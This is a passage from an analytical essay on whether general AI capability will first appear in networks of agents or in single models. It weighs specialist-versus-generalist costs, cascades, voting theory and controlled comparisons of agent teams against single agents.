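The premise that single agents have gaps therefore still holds, but the premise that their gaps differ is doubtful. If no model can design a useful evaluation, the orchestrator has no better model to send the work to. It can ask a person, but the more the network depends on people for judgment, the more it resembles an ordinary company that uses AI rather than a patchwork AGI.

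Leading models differ somewhat in their strengths. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering Fable led by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, and found that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came top overall but was bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

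A company could gain from using one of these models for mathematics and the other for programming. But a three-point gap is small. GPT-6 Astra scored four points more overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested that June, less than three months before Astra's launch. Both models are also strong in both fields, so combining them gives a better generalist. This differs from the picture of limited specialists that become general only together.

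The premise that tasks can be split also holds better for some tasks than for others. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could work on them at once. A long task in its sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Networks are well suited to separate problems, but single agents have been improving rapidly at long tasks. Tomašev and colleagues also gave the limits on how much text a model can handle as a reason to divide up work, and those limits are loosening. Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in one continuous piece of work.

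Finally, connecting agents has become easy. Latent.Space reported that early testers had Astra direct other agents, including some that ran on different companies' models. This supports the idea that networks will do a lot of the work, but the orchestrator in this case was already a leading general model.

### Teams made of copies

Many of the agents in such a team may be copies of one model. This case fits neither the usual picture of a patchwork nor that of a single system. There are many agents, but the copies have the same underlying skills and the same developer.

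If one copy is already general, then single-system AGI came first, and the team is a collective in Ngo's sense rather than a patchwork.

The difficult case is a model that falls just short of general capability. Suppose no copy can do the full range of human tasks alone, but a thousand copies working together can. This counts as patchwork AGI by the test that Tomašev and colleagues propose, because the group routinely solves what no member can. But instead of routing work to complementary specialists, the copies can work on separate parts at the same time, start afresh without the clutter of a long task, take on different roles with different tools, and make several attempts at the same problem.

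If a copy has a 30% chance of solving a problem, ten independent tries give it a 97% chance of solving it at least once. But the team benefits only if it can recognise the right answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests, but it can't test which research direction is the most promising. Repetition may also not help with every task. GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and more copies making the same kind of attempt would presumably fail at those too, so a team that relied on repetition alone could complete about two thirds of the tasks at best. Splitting the work might help with some of the rest, but copies are likely to share whatever misunderstanding made the first one fail.

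Teams of copies do have advantages over mixed groups. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents built on one base model may have fewer conflicts, and that one coordinating agent could deal directly with all of them. Handoffs might also be more reliable, because copies tend to interpret instructions in the same way. This would reduce the handoff problems in the thermometer example, but a team of copies would lack the specialists' higher chance of success at each step.

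If general capability appears in a team of copies first, the lead over single agents may not last long. Suppose a team can handle tasks four times as long as one copy can. If the length of task a single agent can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it would catch up in a little over seven months, at least on work with checkable answers. The model that made the team general would also have to be nearly general itself. Its developer could assemble a team of copies and test it before release, which no one in an open network of different companies' agents could do.

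The patchwork hypothesis is more plausible where agents have different permissions. A hospital's agent can read patient records that no outside agent may see, and a bank's agent can make payments. Improving a general model doesn't give it those permissions. A network that includes both agents can do things that neither could do alone, even if they run on the same model. But the agents in this case differ only in access, so if the model could do both jobs with the right permissions, the general capability is in the model and the network only lets it act in more places.

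## The cost of specialist and generalist models

Even if one model could do every job, buyers might still spread their work over many models to save money. Tomašev and colleagues expect this because, in their view, a top model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses settle for cheaper models that are good enough, and developers build systems that direct each task to a suitable one. They add that if top models became much cheaper, custom specialists might still cost slightly less. But that saving may not cover the buyer's cost of tuning the specialist, checking its work and keeping it up to date.

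### The argument for small specialists

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, sets out the economic case in detail. It defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough for one user. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

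One argument for small specialist models is that an agent uses only a small part of what its model can do. For example, an agent that files expense claims has to read a receipt, choose a category and produce a record in the format the accounting program accepts. A developer can tune a small model to do this in that format every time, whereas a general model can produce many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one.

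Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with seven billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that tuning it takes a few GPU-hours. They suggest that developers record the requests an agent makes to its large model, remove private data, group similar requests, and tune a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The large model would still handle planning and open conversation. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

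Belcak and colleagues estimated the share of requests that small models could handle in three open-source agents: about 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in the workflow tool Open Operator, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through screenshots. These are judgments based on the kinds of request each agent makes, not results from running the agents on small models. These requests can also make up a much smaller share of the cost. If 60% of requests account for only 20% of the bill, moving them to a model that is 20 times cheaper cuts the bill by 19%.

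NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument. Companies that run their own small models need chips and software of the kind it sells, and the paper's examples include several NVIDIA models. But NVIDIA also sells chips that run large models, so it benefits from their use too.

One objection Belcak and colleagues discuss is that larger models understand language and the world better, even on narrow tasks. They reply that tuning can close the gap, and that agents break problems into parts so simple that broad understanding adds little. However, some model still needs that understanding to break the problem up.

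Belcak and colleagues concede more to the objection about economies of scale. A large provider can fill its servers with requests from thousands of customers, while a firm's own specialist may sit idle most of the day. If a specialist is 20 times cheaper per request than a generalist when both run on fully used servers, but the specialist's server is busy only 5% of the time, each request costs the same as one to the provider's generalist. The firm also needs staff to run the server. Belcak and colleagues think better software for sharing servers will help, but admit that the question is still open.

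### Routers and cascades

A buyer can also combine cheap and expensive models. A router reads each request and picks a model before any model has answered. A cascade sends the request to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and calls an expensive model only if the answer fails the check.

A router saves much money only if it can predict which requests the cheap model will get right. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which a cheap model is right 90% of the time, an expensive one is right 99% of the time, and the buyer needs 98%. A router that cannot tell the requests apart has to send 89% of them to the expensive model. Even if the cheap model costs 1/25 as much, the buyer saves only about 11%. Request length is a poor guide to difficulty, since a four-word question about a contract may be much harder than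 finding every email address in a long document.

Hard requests also tend to need longer answers, which reduces the savings from routing. With the same 25-fold price difference, a router that sends only 2% of requests to the expensive model would cut costs 17-fold if all requests used the same number of tokens. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that the reduction is only about 1.5-fold if those 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the others.

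Measured savings vary. FrugalGPT, an early system that combined routing with a cascade, cut costs by up to 98%, according to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026). *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a system that used a small mathematics model's internal activity to predict whether it would solve each problem, and sent the doubtful ones to a larger model. The system matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy but cost only 17% less.

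### When a cascade pays

Suppose a specialist call costs 1 cent, a check costs 1 cent and a generalist call costs 10 cents. The specialist succeeds on 80% of jobs, and the check is always right. Every job costs 2 cents for the specialist and the check, and one job in five also needs the generalist, so the average cost is

1 + 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 cents

compared with 10 cents for using the generalist every time. If *s*, *c* and *g* are the prices of the specialist, the check and the generalist, and *p* is the specialist's success rate, the cascade is cheaper when

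s + c + (1 − p)g < g, or p > (s + c)/g

At these prices, the cascade is cheaper than the generalist alone if the specialist succeeds on more than 20% of jobs. If the generalist's price falls to 2.5 cents, the cascade costs 1 + 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.5 cents, the same as the generalist alone.

If the check is imperfect, *p* in the formula has to be the share of answers it accepts, right or wrong. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer but also half of the wrong ones. It then accepts 90% of answers, and the average cost falls from 4 cents to 3, but one job in ten now comes back wrong. If each mistake costs the buyer more than 70 cents, a generalist that never failed would be cheaper. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that such mistakes can easily get through. A program can confirm that an invoice record has a valid date and a numeric total even though the account number is wrong.

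The jobs that fail the check are usually the hard ones, so the generalist may do worse on them than it does on average. In another of their examples, the second model answers 60% of all requests correctly but only 20% of the hard ones, and the cascade sends it only hard ones.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models usually brought no improvement, and any gain was at most 0.43 points.

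Bouchard then simulated the confidence scores that determine when a cascade moves on to the next model. When accurate scores reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty the models shared, because the later models then failed on many of the same questions. Bouchard tested only general models, so specialists with different weaknesses might do better. But the result suggests that buyers who want to save money will choose a pair of models rather than a large network.

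### Fixed costs

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of creating and maintaining the specialist. Suppose a firm spends $3,000 on preparing data and tuning, and $500 a month on upkeep. Over six months it spends $6,000, which it recovers only if it has enough jobs.

| Generalist's price per job | Cascade's cost per job | Saving per job | Jobs needed to recover $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 4.0 cents | 6.0 cents | 100,000 |
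| 5 cents | 3.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 300,000 |
| 3 cents | 2.6 cents | 0.4 cents | 1,500,000 |
| 2.5 cents | 2.5 cents | none | never recovered |
| 1.5 cents | 2.3 cents | a loss of 0.8 cents | never recovered |

A specialist can lose its advantage even if its running costs fall as fast as the generalist's. If all three prices in the first row fell tenfold, the cascade would still cost 40% as much as the generalist. But the saving per job would be only 0.6 cents, and the firm would need a million jobs to recover its $6,000. Much of that money pays for people's time, which does not get cheaper as computing does.

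Collecting the examples also takes time. A firm with 500 suitable jobs a week needs 20 weeks to record 10,000 of them. By then a better general model may be available, and the firm would have to decide whether to still tune a specialist.

Users of general models have some upkeep too, because a new version can be worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than its predecessor in tests by Artificial Analysis, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, partly because it left out key facts more often. A company that relied on that ability would have to notice the change and adjust. A specialist model that the company runs itself stays the same until the company replaces it.

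### How fast generalists are getting cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance has just been reached, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

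In the cascade example, the saving disappeared when the generalist's price fell fourfold, from 10 cents to 2.5. At the average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, this would happen in about six and a half months if the prices of the specialist and the check stayed the same.

Other estimates of the price decline are much lower. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error. The price did not fall from January to July 2026, and Zhu's data do not establish that the price per completed task fell. At 40% a year, the fourfold fall would take about 2.7 years.

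Roodman and Bye's estimate follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas Zhu's compares list prices across all the models on sale. A buyer who switches models gets closer to the faster rate, though even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than Epoch's figures imply. The list price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year, so a firm that never switches sees little of the decline.

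The cost per completed task is closer to what a buyer of agents pays for. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put this cost at $3.26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point lower. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) showed that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

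OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as an efficient, versatile model for everyday work, which makes it a generalist. If a generalist at 15% of the old price is good enough for the jobs in the cascade example, it costs 1.5 cents, less than the 2 cents for the specialist and the check. The specialist has to compete with the cheapest adequate generalist, which can be far cheaper than the best one.

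Top models do not always get cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scored the same on the firm's general index. Astra did better on coding and used fewer tokens. Buyers who need the newest model for their hardest jobs may keep paying a high price, but they can still save by giving easier jobs to cheaper models.

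### Which models businesses use

Purchasing data show that buyers care about more than price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models. The share of firms using several models rose, but most firms concentrated their use on one. The researchers think many were trying out models rather than relying on several at once. No single model dominated across all uses, so the market as a whole used a more varied mix of models than the typical firm did.

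Open models, which anyone can download and tune, are the natural starting point for building a specialist model. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. But *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of use, found that open models had only about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter by late 2025. If price mattered most, their share should have been much larger.

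Aubakirova and colleagues work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and for OpenRouter, which benefits when customers want a choice of models. They conclude that developers increasingly favour a mix of open and closed models. But a customer who uses one model to write code and another to write stories is not using a network of models. OpenRouter's customers are also probably more inclined to mix models than businesses that buy directly from one developer.

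When prices fall, firms tend to buy better models instead of paying less for the same quality. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year, according to the journal version of Demirer and colleagues' study, as quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. This hurts sellers of cheap specialists, because many customers spend their savings on a stronger generalist.

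The original study also found that a 10% price cut raises use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run. Cheaper models alone are therefore unlikely to cause a surge in the number of agents at work. These data are from 2025, and cheap generalist models have improved considerably since.

### Transaction costs and slow reorganisation

A firm that buys work from an outside agent has transaction costs on top of the price. It has to find the agent, agree on terms, connect its systems and check that it got what it paid for. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) studies how AI agents could take over search, negotiation and communication in markets. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms do work themselves when buying it from outside would cost more.

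These costs affect how many connections a network has. Suppose an outside specialist saves a firm 6 cents per job, but the handoff and payment cost 4 cents. The firm gains 2 cents per job, so if the connection costs $200 to set up, the firm needs 10,000 jobs to break even. If common standards cut the setup cost to $2, it needs only 100. Specialists then become worth using for rare jobs, and the network can have many more connections. But if a cheaper generalist reduces the saving to less than 4 cents per job, the firm loses money on every job it sends to the specialist, even if the connection is free to set up.

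Firms also have to reorganise before agents are of much use to them. An insurer that wants agents to settle claims has to write down rules that its staff know from experience, open its records to the agents and decide who is responsible for mistakes. While the staff do this, they settle fewer claims. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips during the investment and later rises above its starting point. The pattern underlies Tomašev and colleagues' comparison with electricity and information technology.

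This delay weakens the prediction that general capability will appear in a network first. A patchwork that forms through trade needs many firms to connect their agents and give them work, but a laboratory can train and test a general model without waiting for its customers to reorganise. Slow adoption holds back the patchwork more than single-system AGI, at least as long as investors keep funding research before it brings in revenue.

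### When the market would produce a patchwork

With all the costs included, a specialist backed up by a generalist is worth buying when

p × g > s + c + t + F/N

where *t* is the transaction cost per job, *F* is the fixed cost and *N* is the number of jobs that share it. With 1 cent of transaction costs and 200,000 jobs to share the $6,000, the right side comes to 6 cents. The left side is 8 cents if the generalist costs 10, and 4 cents if it costs 5. Specialists are therefore most likely to survive in work such as reading millions of similar invoices, where the volume is high, the task rarely changes and checking is cheap. Firms may also pay extra for a small model that runs on their own machines and keeps their data private.

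But lower costs alone do not create a patchwork AGI. In the cascade example, the generalist can do every job, and the specialist only does some of them more cheaply. A whole economy could work this way and still contain no network that can do something its best member can't.

The price of generalists hardly matters for the jobs that set a patchwork AGI apart, because no generalist can do them. The alternative to a specialist is a human expert, who is usually far more expensive, so even a costly specialist could find buyers. A specialist's advantage over generalists also has to last long enough to repay the cost of building it. This could happen if generalists stopped improving, or if firms tuned specialists on valuable data that the developers of generalists could not get. At present, cheap generalists are improving so quickly that buyers have more reason to build their networks around them.

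## The theory of when a team of agents beats one agent

A buyer can often spend the same money on ten agents or on one agent that works ten times as long. In a matched-budget comparison, the team and the single agent are allowed the same total computation, usually counted in tokens. Without that rule, a team can win by doing more work. One theoretical result from 2026 favours the single agent when it and the team have the same information. Another from the same year gives conditions under which a vote among many weak agents beats the judgment of one stronger agent.

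### Why messages cannot add information

The case for the single agent that Tran and Kiela (2026) make in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* rests on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question. Let *C* be the context, meaning everything a single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning. Let *M* be the messages that a team's members write after reading *C*. The mutual information I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Since the messages depend on the answer only through the context,

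I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary of a contract can leave out a clause, but it can't reveal anything about the contract that the full text doesn't.

Tran and Kiela then use this to compare error rates. A single agent could write the same messages itself and apply whatever rule the team's last agent applies to them. The lowest error rate that any method can reach from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest that any method can reach from *M*.

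The proof assumes that the team computes its messages from the same context the single agent has, and that the single agent uses this context perfectly. The inequality also compares the best possible methods, however long they take, so it does not prove that a single agent makes better use of a fixed budget. For example, two large numbers contain all the information about their product, but somebody with one minute to find it would rather have a page of partial products. The claim about fixed budgets depends on Tran and Kiela's experiments, which support it for questions that combine several facts.

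### When a long context favours fresh agents

Models often overlook or misuse material in a long context, so a single agent may effectively work from a degraded version of *C*. The inequality still limits the messages to what *C* contains, but they may carry more information than the degraded version does. Tran and Kiela accept that a team can beat the single agent in this case.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models how long a task must be for this to happen. In its example, agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions. A single agent's failure rate rises as its context fills up, reaching 5% by the 22nd transaction. A team can avoid this rise by bringing in a new agent after every transaction, but each handoff adds about a 2% risk of failure.

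Let *h* be the cost of a handoff, λ the extra risk per token of context, *k* the number of tokens that each transaction adds, and *n* the length of the handoff note. The team does better when the number of transactions is greater than

2(h + λn) / (λk)

With the illustrative values h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, k = 400 and n = 300, this comes to 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a chain of agents should handle longer ones. If accuracy did not fall as the context grew, λ would be zero and a chain would never beat a single agent.

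But the team's advantage here has little to do with having several agents. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent gets the same benefit at the same cost if it occasionally clears its context and continues from its own notes. The threshold is also higher for models that handle long contexts better.

### When agents know different things

The members of a patchwork are supposed to differ, and Tran and Kiela's proof does not cover agents with different information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple example. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, neither agent can do better than chance at guessing whether the right one arrived. Each agent alone has zero bits of information about the answer, but together they have one bit, which is enough to determine it. No single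 context *C* contains both facts, so the inequality gives no reason to prefer a single agent that reads *C*.

The same applies to tools and training. An agent's message depends on more than *C* if the agent searches a database that the single agent can't open, or if its model learned Japanese medical regulations from documents that other models never saw. Tran and Kiela leave tools out of their study. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) separates the errors a planner could avoid by thinking harder about the reports it already has from the errors that remain until it gets new information. Agents that just discuss the same reports can reduce only the avoidable errors.

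*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither voting nor debate can beat an ideal decision-maker with all the agents' private information. A team can therefore outperform a single agent only when something stops that agent from receiving all the information or using it perfectly, such as privacy rules, the cost of moving the data or the limits of the agent's context. If the information is knowledge the agents gained in training, combining it in one agent would require training one model on all the material, which is roughly what developers of general models try to do.

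The inequality is therefore most damaging to a team of copies that all read the same documents and use the same tools.

### How a majority vote strengthens a weak signal

A team of copies may still be worth having if its members make different mistakes. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) study agents that vote on the same yes-or-no question. They measure each agent by its bias μ, which is twice its accuracy minus one. An agent that guesses at random has a bias of zero, and one that is right 55% of the time has a bias of 0.1.

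The agents vote in layers because no agent can read an unlimited number of messages. For example, an agent that can take in 200,000 tokens can read 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each. To use more than 100 agents, the team has to combine votes in small groups, then combine the groups' results, and so on. Liu and colleagues prove, with the same reasoning that Tran and Kiela use, that without the limit one agent reading every vote would do at least as well as any hierarchy.

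If each member of a group of three is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each member's bias is μ = 2p − 1, the majority's bias is (3μ − μ³)/2. For small μ this is about 1.5μ, so one vote makes a weak signal about 1.5 times as strong.

Two things reduce this gain. The first is shared failure, ρ. With probability ρ, all three agents vote alike, and the group is then no better than one member. The second is imperfect communication. The fidelity γ is one minus twice the chance that a vote gets flipped on its way up, so a fidelity of 0.9 means that 5% of votes arrive reversed. For a weak signal, the gain per layer is

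α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1.5)

With ρ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, α is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.26, so the signal grows from layer to layer. With γ = 0.7, α is 0.98, so the signal shrinks. The table shows the full formula's results for agents that start at 55% accuracy.

| Layers | Agents | Accuracy with fidelity 0.9 | Accuracy with fidelity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 56.3% | 54.9% |
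| 5 | 243 | 65.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86.8% | 54.0% |
| no limit | no limit | 97.2% | 50.0% |

The amplification threshold is α = 1. Above it, even a very weak signal grows until it levels off, while at or below it, adding layers eventually reduces the team to guessing. At this level of shared failure, α equals one at a fidelity of about 0.71, or about one flipped vote in seven. A chain in which agents pass one answer along does worse, because nothing makes up for the losses at each step. After ten steps at a fidelity of 0.9, 35% of the original bias remains.

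### Why amplification is not enough

A team can pass the amplification threshold and still lose at a matched budget, because the same computation would also have improved a single agent. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's bias grows in proportion to x^β, where *x* is the computation it uses and β is the single-agent scaling exponent. The corresponding number for the team is the organisation exponent *s*. With *N* agents in groups of *b*, the bias grows roughly as N^s, where

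s = ln α / ln b

In the example, *s* = ln 1.26 / ln 3, or about 0.21, so ten times as many agents give about 1.6 times the bias. A single agent with ten times the computation has about 1.3 times the bias if β is 0.1, and twice the bias if β is 0.3. In the second case, the computation is better spent on the single agent. The team can beat the single agent only if *s* is greater than β.

The team also needs a token budget large enough to cover its messages. Liu and colleagues give an approximate formula for the minimum. In the example, with 100-token messages, the team needs about 1,100 tokens in total when β is 0.1, and about 16,000 when β is 0.2, just below *s*.

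In this model, a majority-vote hierarchy's organisation exponent can't exceed 0.5, however large the groups are. If a single agent's bias grows at least as fast as the square root of its computation, voting can't catch up with the single agent.

These rules hold only while the votes are still weak. With a very large budget, the better method is the one whose error rate levels off lower. Anchan and Sen give an example in which one short attempt fails 16% of the time, and thinking for longer reduces this to 8% at best. In their model, a large vote eventually beats longer thinking if shared failure is below about 0.5, and loses to it otherwise.

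### Shared mistakes

Liu and colleagues' model probably underestimates shared failure. It assumes that agents in the same group can fail together, but that each group does so independently of the others. Branches of the hierarchy can therefore correct one another, and with perfect communication the hierarchy approaches 100% accuracy even if ρ is 0.9. Copies of one AI model are unlikely to behave like this, because a misunderstanding in one branch will probably recur in the others.

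Anchan and Sen consider an event that affects every voter at once. If one agent is wrong with probability ε and the shared failure is ρ, a vote's error rate cannot fall below ρε. For agents with 55% accuracy and ρ = 0.2, the floor is 0.2 × 0.45, or 9%, even with perfect communication and unlimited agents.

Another way to see the limit is to ask how many independent voters a team is worth. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the formula

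N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. This never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents give a result about as steady as ten independent ones would.

The accuracy of a large vote depends on how often a question is so misleading that each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. The correlation alone doesn't determine this accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth. Its average accuracy is 75%. A large vote gets the ordinary questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 90% of the time.

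Now suppose the model is right 90% of the time on seven questions in ten and 40% of the time on the other three. Its average is again 75%, but a large vote is right only 70% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. How often agents make the same errors can also depend on the type of case. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models panels whose members may share more errors on good cases than on bad ones, or the reverse, a difference that a single correlation would hide.

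Mixing different models in a team should help, provided they fail on different questions. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) counts two agents that reason almost identically as one source of evidence, even though both cost money to run.

### What the voting model leaves out

Liu and colleagues present their model as a way to find the main bottleneck and do not expect it to predict real systems precisely. They checked the amplification threshold in simulations that share the model's assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show that AI agents behave this way.

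In the model, all the agents answer the same question. But much of the work in a patchwork involves different jobs, such as translating a manual and analysing accuracy tests for an application. The results have to fit together, and voting can't do that.

In the model, the team also has no way to test its answers. If it could test them, one correct attempt would be enough, even if most attempts were wrong. Even without a test, the right answer to an open question can be the most common one without having a majority, because the wrong answers may be scattered among many possibilities.

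A single fidelity number is also too simple for real communication, because agents can ask for what they need. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent has an error code and another has a manual that lists a yes-or-no decision for each of 64 codes. If the agent with the manual must speak first, it has to send all 64 decisions, which takes 64 bits. If it hears the code first, the exchange takes only seven bits, six for the code and one for the answer.

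The voting model's most serious omission for the patchwork hypothesis is that it doesn't describe agents exchanging information and dividing up work, which a patchwork AGI would mainly rely on. By the formula for bias, if every agent starts with a bias of zero, the group's bias is also zero, however many layers it has. Voting can therefore make a weak ability reliable, but it can't create an ability that none of the voters has. The two agents with the connectors would stay at 50% however often they voted, although either could settle the question by telling the other which connector it saw.

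## Experiments comparing teams of agents with single agents

Early experiments suggested that teamwork was an easy way to improve a model, but many of them compared a team with one agent that answered once, so the team also used far more computation. In the multi-agent debates that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy rose with the number of agents even when the agents only voted.

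*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the same five agents before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, so the gain came from asking five times, and debating removed part of that gain.

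In Anthropic's 2025 research system, a lead agent split a question among subagents that searched in parallel. Anthropic reported that the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the system's performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the extra computation.

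Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure that removes this advantage. They divide the team's score, Φ_M, by the best score a single agent can reach with the same resources, Φ_S:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

If a team solves 60% of tasks and a single agent with the same budget solves 50%, the collaboration gain Γ is 1.2. A value above one shows that the way the team works improves results, but not whether its members had different skills.

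### Which tasks suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the broadest controlled comparisons, which they extended in 2026. The comparison covers 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a decentralised team has its agents debate, and a hybrid team combines the two. Single agents and teams had the same tools and prompts, and the single agent got extra rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

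| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised (+80.8%) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised (+9.2%) | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised (+5.6%) | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent (+1.7%) | −19.2% |
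| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (−2.1%) | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (−39.1%) | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in finance is a rise of 28 percentage points. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

Transcripts of the agents' work help explain the two extremes. In finance, one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulatory news and business operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent did these searches one after another and often covered too little. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages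 about a job that one agent could do alone.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings diminishing or negative returns once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. This threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. If it holds in general, adding agents will help less as models improve. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old.

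The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than it looks. The regression term that matters is the interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's score. It is significant by itself (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for testing 19 terms at once, or after allowing for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score, as a separate term, stays significant after both adjustments, but this mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. Workbench is also an exception to the threshold, because a single agent already solved 62.9% of tasks there and the debating team still did slightly better.

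The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it predicts a little over a third of the variation in scores. A simpler version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full version picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but it has trouble predicting scores on a new benchmark.

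The budgets may also have favoured the teams. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent achieved about three times as much success per token, which suggests that the team used more tokens in total.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways teams of agents fail and grouped them into three categories. Some failures start with the specification, such as a vague instruction from an orchestrator. Others are misalignments between agents, such as two agents working from different versions of a file. The rest are failures of verification, such as a team handing in a report that nobody checked.

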